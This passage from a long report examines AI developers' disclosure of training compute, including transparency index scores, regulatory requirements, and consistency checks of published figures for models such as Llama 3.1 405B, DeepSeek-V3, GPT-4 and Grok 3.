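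Every model in the table with a published parameter count has open weights. Among the closed models, only Inflection-2 has a published total for training compute, which its developer gave as a round number. Public information about training compute therefore comes mostly from open models, which may not be their developers' largest.

### Reasons for withholding, and the replies

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* in March 2023 that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition for withholding details of GPT-4. A rival that knows a model's training compute and test scores can work out how much ability the developer gets from each FLOP. If the developer gets much more than the rival does, the rival knows there is a better method to look for. A rival that also knows the number of parameters and training tokens can see how the developer divided its compute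 between a larger model and more data, and can copy that division.

Publishing only the total training compute reveals less than publishing the figures used to calculate it. DeepSeek published those figures, much of its method and the model itself, but it wanted other people to use its open models. A company that earns its money from a closed model has more to lose. The objection that disclosure helps competitors is reasonable for exact figures on release day, but much weaker for a rounded total a year later.

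OpenAI's safety reason is harder to assess because the company did not explain it in the report. Others might learn from a published total how much compute is enough to reach a given ability, and be encouraged to buy it. This is a concern if developers are racing. But a total doesn't show how to train a model, and a group that can pay for tens of thousands of chips can make its own estimate. Announcing a "largest-ever" run also encourages rivals to spend more, and OpenAI still did so for Astra.

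Developers might also cite security, since details of where and how they train could help a thief or saboteur. This is a good reason to withhold information about buildings and networks, but it hardly applies to a total FLOP count, which could come from any data centre. For Astra, OpenAI named the training site but withheld the total compute.

Lawsuits give developers a reason to be vague about data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A very large token count might make it harder for a company to argue that it had licensed most of its text, but a compute total does not identify any books. OpenAI's EU summary is more sensitive because it names sources of training data. OpenAI states there that it trained Astra on text from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and on pages its own crawler collected, and that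 it may also use people's conversations with ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings.

Some organisations publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases the weights, training data, code and training records of its OLMo models. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in Wan and colleagues' transparency index, and disclosed six items that no other company did. These examples show that full disclosure is practical, but neither organisation competes to have the most capable model. Llama 3.1 is better evidence, because it was among the largest models of its time. Even so, Meta earned most of its money from advertising and was giving the model away, so it had less to lose than OpenAI from publishing the model's total training compute.

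### Figures that go to regulators

Developers that don't publish their training compute may still have to disclose it to a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's parameters, training time and training compute, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a standard form for this documentation. OpenAI states in its summary for Astra that it has signed the Code. Signatories agree to keep the form up to date, and the Code encourages them to consider publishing some of it but doesn't require them to. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Being on the list would not prove that a model had passed 1e25 FLOP, because the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

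California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 1e26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a report with each new such model, covering topics such as its intended uses and restrictions. The largest companies must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not require developers to publish training compute. If a developer says it is publishing a report because the law requires one, readers can infer that the model exceeded 1e26 operations, which is another lower bound.

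## What transparency indices have recorded

Judging whether AI companies as a group have become more secretive requires asking them all the same questions more than once. Researchers led from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) have done this three times with the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which scores each company out of 100 for what it discloses about its main foundation model, a large general model that can serve as the basis for many products. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. These numbers are usually read as showing a decline in transparency, as in the title of Stanford HAI's announcement of the latest results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

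Most of the latest fall in scores comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The evidence on training compute is narrower, but that change does not explain it as easily, because at least one company published its total in 2024 and refused to do so in 2025. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), listed no later edition at the end of July 2026, so the latest scores describe models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

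### How a company gets its score

Each of the 100 indicators is a question about one kind of information, and a company scores one point or none on each. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model (data, labour, compute and methods), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company oversees that use. All points count equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use as its total training compute.

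For that edition, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies for a report answering all 100 questions about their flagship model. Seven agreed. The team searched websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings to write reports for six other companies that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Two researchers each scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion.

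Each company then saw its draft scores and could reply. On average, companies corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators, and scores rose by nearly 10 points, about a quarter of the final average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work it puts into answering.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Much of that gap probably comes from information that only the company could supply, such as an organisation chart. Secretive companies may also be less willing to write a report. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the model's weights are public. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5, so they were somewhat more open even where the report made little difference.

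A zero for one of the other six companies could also mean that the researchers had missed something, so they supplemented their own search with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. For each company, the agent found extra information on about 13 of the 100 indicators, but on at most one in the group of 34 that includes compute. The zeros for compute are therefore probably real.

### The nine compute indicators

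Nine of the indicators concern compute. They ask whether the company discloses:

- the compute used in the final training run;
- the compute used to build the model, including experiments;
- how long the final run took;
- the type and number of chips;
- who provided the computing;
- the energy used;
- the carbon emitted;
- the water used;
- how the company divides compute among its teams.

To earn the first of these points, a company must give a total that covers every stage of training and explain how it measured that total. The total needs only one significant figure, so one rounded to 1e25 FLOP could be anything from 9.5e24 to 1.5e25.

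The table shows the 2025 results. "Calculable" in the last column means that the company published enough for outsiders to work out a total but did not state one itself.

| Company | Model | Overall score | Compute points (of 9) | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 9 | Stated |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | 9 | Stated |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 2 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 0 | No |
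| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 | No |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | 1 | No |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 0 | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 4 | Calculable |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 2 | Calculable |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 1 | Calculable |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | 0 | No |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 1 | No |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | 0 | No |

(Wan and colleagues give two scores each for Anthropic, 46 and 43, and Meta, 31 and 28. The table uses the higher ones, which match the published average.)

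Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute the final run used, and only they gave a figure that included experiments. Amazon, Google, Alibaba and xAI each got their single point for naming their computing provider. All four said they had used their own machines, so the disclosure probably told readers little new.

Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most opaque about the models thought to have used the most compute. This observation relies on Epoch AI's estimates, because the developers have published nothing better. The costs reported by IBM and Writer, the two most open companies, fit the pattern. IBM put the final pre-training run of an 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $2 million, and Writer said it had spent about $6 million on compute. At the price Denain and Wu assumed, roughly $2.2 million for 1e24 FLOP, those sums would buy about 1e24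 and 3e24 FLOP, both well below the EU's threshold of 1e25.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) includes a sample answer to its question about the final training run, which cites the Frontier Model Forum's method for measuring training compute. The five Forum members in the index earned only 4 of a possible 45 compute points between them, and none stated a total in FLOP. Google told the researchers that it endorsed the Forum's method but would not publish the results, mainly to protect trade secrets.

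Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of training. Meta reported that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions, which it counted as zero because it matches its electricity use with renewable energy. More disclosure of this kind would also help people who estimate compute, because they could use an energy figure, along with the chips' power draw and speed, as a rough check on a FLOP total.

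### Totals that earn no point

The compute points understate what outsiders can learn about some models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that anyone can estimate DeepSeek-R1's training compute from the chip-hours DeepSeek published. It still gives DeepSeek no point for compute usage because the company had not stated a total in FLOP.

The scorers were more generous about training time. DeepSeek had written that pre-training took 3.7 days per trillion tokens. The scorers calculated from this that pre-training took about 55 days, added 12 days for the later training that produced R1, and awarded the point. They could have calculated total compute in a similar way.

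Meta and Alibaba also published the ingredients of a total without earning the point. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, the model card for Llama 4, shows that the version called Scout had the same 17 billion active parameters as Maverick but about 40 trillion tokens of training data, which gives:

6 × 17e9 × 40e12 ≈ 4.1e24 FLOP

This is nearly twice Maverick's total, although Scout is the smaller model, with 109 billion total parameters to Maverick's 400 billion. If the researchers had asked whether an outsider could find or calculate a total, five of the 13 companies would have passed instead of two.

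A company's overall score is an even poorer guide to its openness about compute. Anthropic ranked fourth overall but scored no points on compute. Alibaba ranked tenth, though outsiders can calculate the training compute of its model but not of Anthropic's.

### How much of the fall is real

Between 2024 and 2025, the researchers changed which companies they scored and which questions they asked, and fewer companies agreed to write reports. Each of these changes could lower the average score without any company becoming more secretive.

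Most of the 17-point fall in the overall average came from the change in which companies were scored. In the published scores, the nine companies in both editions fell from an average of about 55 to 49, which accounts for roughly 6 of the 17 points. The rest of the fall occurred because the five companies that left the index had averaged over 60 in 2024, while the four that joined (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged only 21.5 in 2025.

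Even the fall of 6 points depends heavily on Mistral, which dropped from 55 to 18. Its 2024 entry was for Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. In 2025 the researchers scored Mistral Medium 3, a closed-weight model, and Mistral did not write its own report. Without Mistral, the average for the remaining eight fell by only 1 or 2 points. Some individual scores in that group changed much more. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16.

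Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. The researchers adapted 36 from earlier indicators and added 55 new ones. Many became stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point by describing in general terms what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore lose points. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for a company's five largest data sources instead of all of them. The published scores don't separate the effect of these changes from a real fall in disclosure.

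The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. Companies that write reports score about twice as high on average, so this drop probably lowered the 2025 average. But a company that stops answering has become less open in at least one way, whatever the questions are. Some companies that declined gave reasons that had little to do with secrecy. One said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

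The rise from 37 to 58 in 2024 needs similar caution. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the previous edition, only six months later, but collected the information differently. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, whereas in 2024 they asked companies for reports and published them. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which was a real gain in openness, though much of it happened because the researchers had asked.

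Six companies appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their average score rose from 36 points in 2023 to 43 in 2025, despite the stricter questions. Meta's and OpenAI's scores fell, from the two highest of the six in 2023 to the two lowest in 2025.

### What changed in compute disclosure

For compute, the companies' answers are more useful to compare than their scores. The subjects of the compute indicators changed less than those of the index as a whole. The earlier editions had seven compute indicators. The 2025 edition kept the subjects of six, replaced a general question about environmental impact with one about water, and added questions about R&D compute and how companies divide compute among their teams.

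AI21 Labs is the clearest case because it wrote its own report both times. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), which covers the model Jurassic-2, the company disclosed the model's total compute (6.00e23 FLOP), parameter count (60 billion), training data (1.2 trillion tokens), training time (8 weeks) and chips (768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 Google TPUs), along with energy and carbon figures. None of this had been public before. AI21 Labs earned six of the seven compute points.

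A year later, AI21 Labs disclosed much less. According to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, which covers Jamba 1.6, the company answered "Not Disclosed" to the questions about total compute, R&D compute and training time. It answered each of the questions about energy, carbon and water with the same paragraph about its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. Jamba 1.6 has open weights, and the company gave its parameter count (94 billion active out of 398 billion) and said it had used about 1,500 chips. But without the number of tokens or the training time, outsiders can't calculate total compute with either formula.

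Stricter questions can't explain the difference, because the 2025 answers would have earned only two of the seven points available in 2024. The 2025 rules require a method for the compute, energy and carbon figures, and chip-hours as well as the length of the run. On a strict reading of those rules, the detailed 2024 answers would have earned two points out of nine, for the chips and the computing provider. AI21 Labs earned the same score in 2025 after withholding most of the information. It could probably have supplied the missing details when the researchers invited replies, but the example shows that scores from different editions are a poor measure of what a company published.

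OpenAI also disclosed less in 2025. It named no computing provider, though it had named Microsoft Azure in 2024, and it earned no compute points.

Wan and colleagues count Meta's answer about hardware as another step backwards, which is debatable. In 2024, Meta reported using 16,000 A100 chips. In 2025, it reported 7.38 million hours on H100 chips but not how many chips it had used. The second answer is more useful for estimating compute because it includes the running time.

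The index also missed some of the most useful disclosures because it scores one model per company in each edition. Meta published its detailed figures for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, two months after the 2024 edition came out. By the time the researchers chose models for the next edition, Meta's flagship was Llama 4, so they never scored Llama 3.1. OpenAI published the chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b too late for the 2025 edition, and the model was not its flagship.

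In 2025, the six companies that appear in every edition earned 6 of a possible 54 compute points, 4 of them for naming a computing provider. None stated its total compute in FLOP. AI21 Labs and OpenAI clearly disclosed less about compute than they had a year earlier, but two companies are too few to establish an industry-wide trend.

### Points for disclosure, not accuracy

The scorers decide whether a company has disclosed something, not whether it is true. AI21 Labs' total for Jurassic-2 shows the difference. The company's own parameter and token counts give:

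6 × 60e9 × 1.2e12 ≈ 4.3e23 FLOP

The total AI21 Labs reported is about 40% higher. The extra compute could have gone to post-training, to training on some of the text more than once, or to experiments. Under the 2024 rules, a company was supposed to make clear whether its total covered a single run or other work as well. AI21 Labs gave only the number, but the scorers awarded the point.

The scorers also accepted a carbon figure of "2-300" tons from AI21 Labs. Taken literally, the top of that range is 150 times the bottom, but the scorers evidently read it as 200 to 300 tons, since they noted that the first digit could be 2 or 3. That reading is almost certainly right, because AI21 Labs also reported using 570 to 760 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would produce 214 to 285 tons at the average rate for US data centres that FMTI uses in a sample answer. But the scorers' written explanation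 covers only the figure's precision, not whether it agreed with the reported energy use.

Under the 2025 rules, a company can earn the points for energy, carbon and water by explaining what information it lacks and why, without giving a figure. For compute, it must provide a number and a method, but the scorers do not repeat the calculation. IBM earned nine points by answering all nine questions, and would have earned the same score if its FLOP total had been wrong by a factor of ten.

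## Testing a figure when the developer publishes the details

Some developers publish enough for outsiders to calculate training compute in two ways, once from the model and its data and once from the chips. Comparing the two results, known as a consistency check, can catch mistakes and some false claims, but a developer could pass the check by making up figures that agree with each other.

### How the check works

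Both formulas need published inputs, and the one that developers most often leave out is utilisation. Outsiders therefore usually solve for it:

1. Multiply 6 by the active parameters and the number of tokens processed, to get the operations that training required.
2. Multiply the chip-hours by 3,600 and by the chip's peak speed, to get the most operations the chips could have done.
3. Divide the first number by the second. The result is the implied utilisation.
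4. Compare it with the utilisation the developer reports, or with the 20 to 60% that Erben and colleagues give as the usual range.

A result above 100% is impossible, so at least one input must be wrong. A very low result is harder to interpret, because the chips may have run inefficiently or the hours may include work that the token count leaves out. For the check to work, the tokens and the chip-hours must cover the same stages of training.

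### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published the inputs for its largest Llama 3.1 model in two places. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical paper, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B* reproduces, gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. The card's total of 39.3 million hours covers three models. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers.

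- Operations required: 6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP
- Most the chips could do: 30.84e6 × 3,600 × 9.89e14 ≈ 1.1e26 FLOP
- Implied utilisation: about 35%

The first figure matches Meta's stated total. Meta probably used the same formula, so the match is weak evidence that the inputs are true, and the chip-hours are a better test.

Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43%, above the implied 35%. Downtime probably explains part of the gap. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and said useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. At Meta's reported speed of 400 trillion operations per second per chip, training on 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 26 million chip-hours, or 29 million if the chips were idle for a tenth of the time.

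Meta also trained the model on about 800 billion tokens of longer passages. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 15.6 trillion includes them. If it doesn't, the expected time rises to nearly 31 million hours, almost exactly what Meta reported. Some of that agreement is luck, because the downtime is a rough figure and Meta's hours may include post-training.

Other organisations' counts of the operations are close to Meta's. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 2,448 billion operations per token for training Llama 3.1 405B, or 3.8e25 FLOP in total. That paper comes from DeepSeek, a competitor of Meta's that had no obvious reason to make Meta's figure look right. Nvidia's figure works out higher, at about 2,650 billion operations per token or 4.1e25 FLOP, probably because it includes more of the computation for attention.

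Meta's description of the training also allows a rough check on the number of tokens. The software adjusts the parameters after each batch of text. Meta's batches held about 16.8 million tokens for most of the run, and half that for the first 2.87 trillion tokens, so training on 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 million batches. Meta had planned its learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, for 1.2 million batches. The two batch counts differ by about 10%.

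This calculation also reveals a slip in the paper, which describes the smaller batches as 8 million *sequences* of 8,192 tokens. Meta evidently meant 8 million tokens, because with batches of 8 million sequences it would have processed 2.87 trillion tokens in about 44 batches.

The published figures for the smaller Llama 3.1 models fit together less well. Meta reports in the model card that it trained the family on more than 15 trillion tokens, and lists 7.0 million chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for the 8-billion-parameter one. At 15 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation is 25% for the larger model and 14% for the smaller, which is below the usual range. Attention accounts for a larger share of the computation in a small model, but including it would raise the 14% only to about 16%. Meta may have run the smallest model inefficiently, trained it on more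 text, or included other work in its hours, but outsiders can't determine which from these figures.

### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives all the inputs. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Training it to handle longer passages took another 119,000 GPU hours and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. The check should use the pre-training hours because the 14.8 trillion tokens cover only that stage. According to Denain and Wu, the H800 has the same peak 16-bit speed as the H100.

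- Operations required: 6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP
- Most the chips could do: 2.664e6 × 3,600 × 9.89e14 ≈ 9.5e24 FLOP
- Implied utilisation: about 35%

That is the same utilisation as for Llama 3.1 405B, but the comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency. Meta used the 16-bit peak to calculate its figure, while DeepSeek did most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. DeepSeek's utilisation would be lower if measured against the higher 8-bit peak.

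Analysts also disagree about the H800's peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* assumes that DeepSeek had the slower PCIe version and calculates utilisation of about 23%. If DeepSeek's chips matched the H100's 8-bit speed, utilisation would be 17%.

The last column of the table uses Zhao and colleagues' count of about 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3. The simple formula gives 222 billion because it leaves out some of the operations for attention.

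| Peak speed assumed | Operations per second | Utilisation by the formula | Utilisation by Zhao and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.89e14 | 35% | 39% |
| 8-bit, slower H800 | 1.513e15 | 23% | 25% |
| 8-bit, same as H100 | 1.979e15 | 17% | 19% |

The fairest peak is somewhere between the 16-bit and 8-bit figures, because DeepSeek kept attention and several other parts of the model in higher-precision formats. The choice does not affect the total of 3.3e24 FLOP, which comes from parameters and tokens, but it would greatly change an estimate made from chip-hours alone. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, that estimate would be 2.8e24 FLOP with the 16-bit peak and 5.7e24 with the 8-bit peak.

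The model's design probably explains the low utilisation of around 20%, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts (the separate blocks in a mixture of experts), most of them on other chips. Over the whole run, the forward pass alone sent about 1e20 bytes to the experts. Epoch AI calculated that this would take more than 11 days if it all went over the slower of the cluster's two networks. Including the data sent back from the experts and the backward pass, communication could have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided this by sending data while the chips were calculating and by keeping more of the traffic on the faster network.

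### The dispute over DeepSeek's costs

In December 2024, DeepSeek published a training cost of $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. At the time, Simon Willison wrote in *DeepSeek v3* that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model, at least by 2024 standards, for less than $6 million. He noted that Llama 3.1 405B had taken 11 times as many chip-hours.

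The argument grew after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Many people doubted that a company could have produced such a model so cheaply. Some suspected that DeepSeek had understated the resources used in the training run. Others accepted the figure for the run but objected that it covered only a small part of the cost of developing the model.

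Epoch AI called the first suspicion implausible because the number of tokens was in line with other models of that scale and the number of chip-hours was, if anything, high for the work involved. This is a good argument against the idea that DeepSeek hid chip-hours. If the true number had been twice the reported one, the real utilisation would have been half the implied figure, or about 9 to 17%. Utilisation that low would be very poor, and hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's detailed published account of how it made its chips efficient.

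V3's test scores also made people suspicious of its reported compute, because it did much better than Llama 3 70B, which had taken about twice as much. Epoch AI attributed the difference mainly to better algorithms, since V3 had design improvements that Llama lacked. That explanation is likely, because DeepSeek had published the improvements and anyone could study them in the model. But an understated token count would also make a model look unusually good for its compute, so the scores alone can't show whether the reported figure is accurate.

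The second objection was about money. heise online's *DeepSeek* reported claims from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, that DeepSeek had access to tens of thousands of chips, including some covered by US export bans. So the $5.6 million was probably a small part of the full bill. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, listed costs that sceptics said the figure left out, including salaries, data, failed runs and other research.

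Owning that many chips would not contradict DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on 2,048 chips. With 20,000 it could have finished in under six days, but it could also have used most of them for experiments or serving customers. The claim does make it much less believable that DeepSeek was a small company with few resources.

DeepSeek had said in its report that the $5.576 million excluded earlier research and experiments, so it agreed with the sceptics on this point. Many people mistook the cost of one run for the cost of developing the model. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs accounted for 9.6% to 22.6% of R&D compute spending. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its R&D compute spending would total about $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek wasn't one of the three companies and the $2 hourly rate was an assumption.

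DeepSeek benefited from the smaller number. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes DeepSeek as competing with Meta to lead in open-weight models, and urges readers to consider how far the compute figures served that story. This is a reason to examine DeepSeek's figures carefully, though a company that wanted to hide its compute could have published nothing about it, as many of its American rivals did.

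Most of the dispute was therefore about DeepSeek's total spending, which a consistency check can't test. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported the cost of the final run. Based on its calculations, the published total for that run is probably about right, but this isn't proof because the calculations start from DeepSeek's own figures.

### Checking reinforcement learning

The $5.6 million also excluded the training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek published less about this stage, so Epoch AI had to estimate it. In the main reinforcement learning run, the model made about 8,000 training steps with answers averaging 4,000 tokens. Epoch AI assumed that each step used 1,024 questions and 64 answers to each, as in DeepSeek's earlier work:

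8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

It assumed 8 operations per active parameter for each token, because DeepSeek's attention method makes generating text unusually compute-intensive. The result is about 6e23 FLOP, which would cost roughly $1 million. The number of questions is the least certain input. If DeepSeek used 512 questions at each step, the total would be half as large.

Epoch AI had no chip-hour total to compare this with, so it used DeepSeek's prices. At the company's undiscounted rate for V3, generating 2 trillion tokens would have cost a customer $2.2 million, and at the discounted rate about $600,000. These prices cover only generation and may be above or below DeepSeek's own costs, but they suggest that $1 million is the right order of magnitude.

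Reinforcement learning can add much more to the compute total in newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model from the developer Reflection with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion pre-training tokens. The formula gives 3.3e24 FLOP, almost the same as for DeepSeek-V3. But Reflection then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. If it used all of them throughout, that is about 7 million chip-hours, 2.5 times what DeepSeek used for all of V3's training, and on newer chips. Reflection says the model generated more than 100 million attempts, but to calculate compute from that count, outsiders would also need to know how long the attempts were and how the developer trained on them.

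### What open weights confirm

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters from the sizes of its matrices. Most of DeepSeek-V3's are in its experts, which Epoch AI counted from the model's public configuration file:

58 layers × 256 experts × 3 matrices × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) works through the rest of the model layer by layer and reaches the 671 billion that DeepSeek reported. Its figures also confirm the number of active parameters. For any one token, each of the 61 layers uses about 187 million parameters for attention and 396 million for the rest of its work. The model also has two tables of 927 million parameters each for converting between tokens and numbers:

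61 × (187e6 + 396e6) + 2 × 927e6 ≈ 37.4 billion

Outsiders can also test whether a claimed training speed is realistic by briefly training the same design on their own chips. Nvidia publishes instructions for doing this with Llama 3.1 405B. In its example, the user runs 50 training steps, each of which takes 12.8 seconds and processes 252 passages of 8,192 tokens. That is about 161,000 tokens a second, or 72 days for a trillion tokens. Dividing the tokens per second by the number of chips gives a speed per chip to compare with Meta's.

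A test like this can confirm roughly how many tokens a chip can process in an hour, but not how many hours the developer trained for. The downloaded weights contain no record of the training hours or the number of tokens. Outsiders can therefore independently confirm only the parameter count, one of the three numbers used in the check.

### How large a false claim could pass

If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens, twice what it reported, in the hours it stated, the true utilisation would have been 35 to 45% at the 8-bit peaks, well within the usual range. So the check would not have revealed that the published compute total was half the real one.

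The check is stricter for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta measured its speed against the 16-bit peak. Training on twice the tokens in the same hours would mean 69% utilisation, which is above the usual range and far above the 38 to 43% Meta reported. A halved token count would therefore look suspicious, but only to someone who recalculated the utilisation from other evidence.

Neither check would catch a developer that reported half its true token count and half its true chip-hours. The implied utilisation would be unchanged, and the published total would be half the true one. DeepSeek stated its training time in several ways (180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, 3.7 days per trillion on 2,048 chips, and less than two months in all), but anyone can calculate each of these from the others, so comparing them can reveal a typing error but not a false starting figure.

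Publishing a detailed false account would still be risky for the developer, because many employees would know the real figures and the published batch sizes, speeds and schedules would all have to match the false total.

### How Epoch AI records reported totals

When a developer states a total, Epoch AI enters it in its database as given, without requiring a consistency check. Inflection-2's total therefore qualifies for the same Confident grade as Llama 3.1 405B's, even though outsiders can check only the Llama figure. Epoch AI sometimes examines a developer's claim separately, as it did with DeepSeek's.

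The DeepSeek dispute did not show any published training total to be false. This is only mildly reassuring, because a false total with matching details would be hard to expose. Outsiders can find errors only where published details disagree, as with Meta's slip about batch sizes or the 40% gap between AI21 Labs' total for Jurassic-2 and its own parameter and token counts.

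## Estimating compute when the developer publishes nothing

For most closed models, outsiders have neither a published figure for training compute nor the data to calculate one, so they estimate it from leaked hardware details, test scores, or the model's size, inferred from its answers and speed. These estimates can show whether training took closer to 1e24 or 1e26 FLOP, but they are rarely accurate enough to rank two rival models.

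### GPT-4 and the leaked hardware figures

The usual estimate for GPT-4, 2.1e25 FLOP, comes from the hardware formula and from inputs that OpenAI did not release. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023 that OpenAI had trained the model for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, an Epoch AI analysis, uses the same duration. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12e14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Assuming 95 days at 33% utilisation:

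25,000 × 3.12e14 × 0.33 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1e25 FLOP

If the leak is accurate, this estimate can't be far wrong, because utilisation anywhere from 20 to 60%, with any duration in the reported range, would give between 1.2e25 and 4.0e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's Speculative grade allows an error of a factor of 31 mainly because the leak could be wrong. Epoch AI warns that Speculative entries in its database may rely on leaks, or on developers' statements as vague as "months" of training.

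Epoch AI seems to trust the GPT-4 figure more than that grade suggests. In mid-2025, it listed the models it believed had taken at least 1e25 FLOP to train. The list used three different labels, and GPT-4 got the middle one, "Low-precision".

Inflection AI provided an indirect check when it said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. It had earlier said that Inflection-2, a weaker model, used about 1e25 FLOP. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much, GPT-4 used at least 2.5e25 FLOP, about 20% more than Epoch AI's estimate. But Inflection AI was a competitor with no obvious access to OpenAI's records, and it may have relied on the same leak.

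### Satellite images and GPT-4.5

The hardware evidence for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is more varied but less exact. Epoch AI needed the cost of the training run to estimate OpenAI's spending, so it assumed that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. It based the chip range on a third party's estimate and its own analysis of satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona.

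Assuming 40% utilisation of peak 16-bit throughput, the low inputs give 1.2e26 FLOP and the high inputs give 5.6e26. The true range is probably a little narrower, since both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP, about half the low end of the hardware range. That estimate apparently comes from the model's test scores. The hardware range is the better guide, because Epoch AI said in its spending estimate that it had more evidence about the cluster and duration than about the FLOP total.

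A count of chips at one site could also be too low. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster" and that OpenAI had to train across several. The count could instead be too high if some of the chips were doing other work.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Epoch AI estimated Grok 3's training compute from the training time, the hardware available to xAI, and statements by the company and Elon Musk. The mid-2025 list gives the estimate as 4.6e26 FLOP and labels it "High-precision", the same label it gives the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. The label is generous for Grok 3, because xAI published neither the training tokens nor the chip-hours, while Meta published both for Llama.

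The company's claim to have used ten times the compute of previous leading models is only a loose check on the estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP. Ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 would be 2.1e26 FLOP, and ten times Meta's total for Llama 3.1 405B would be 3.8e26. Both are below the estimate, but not by enough to rule it out.

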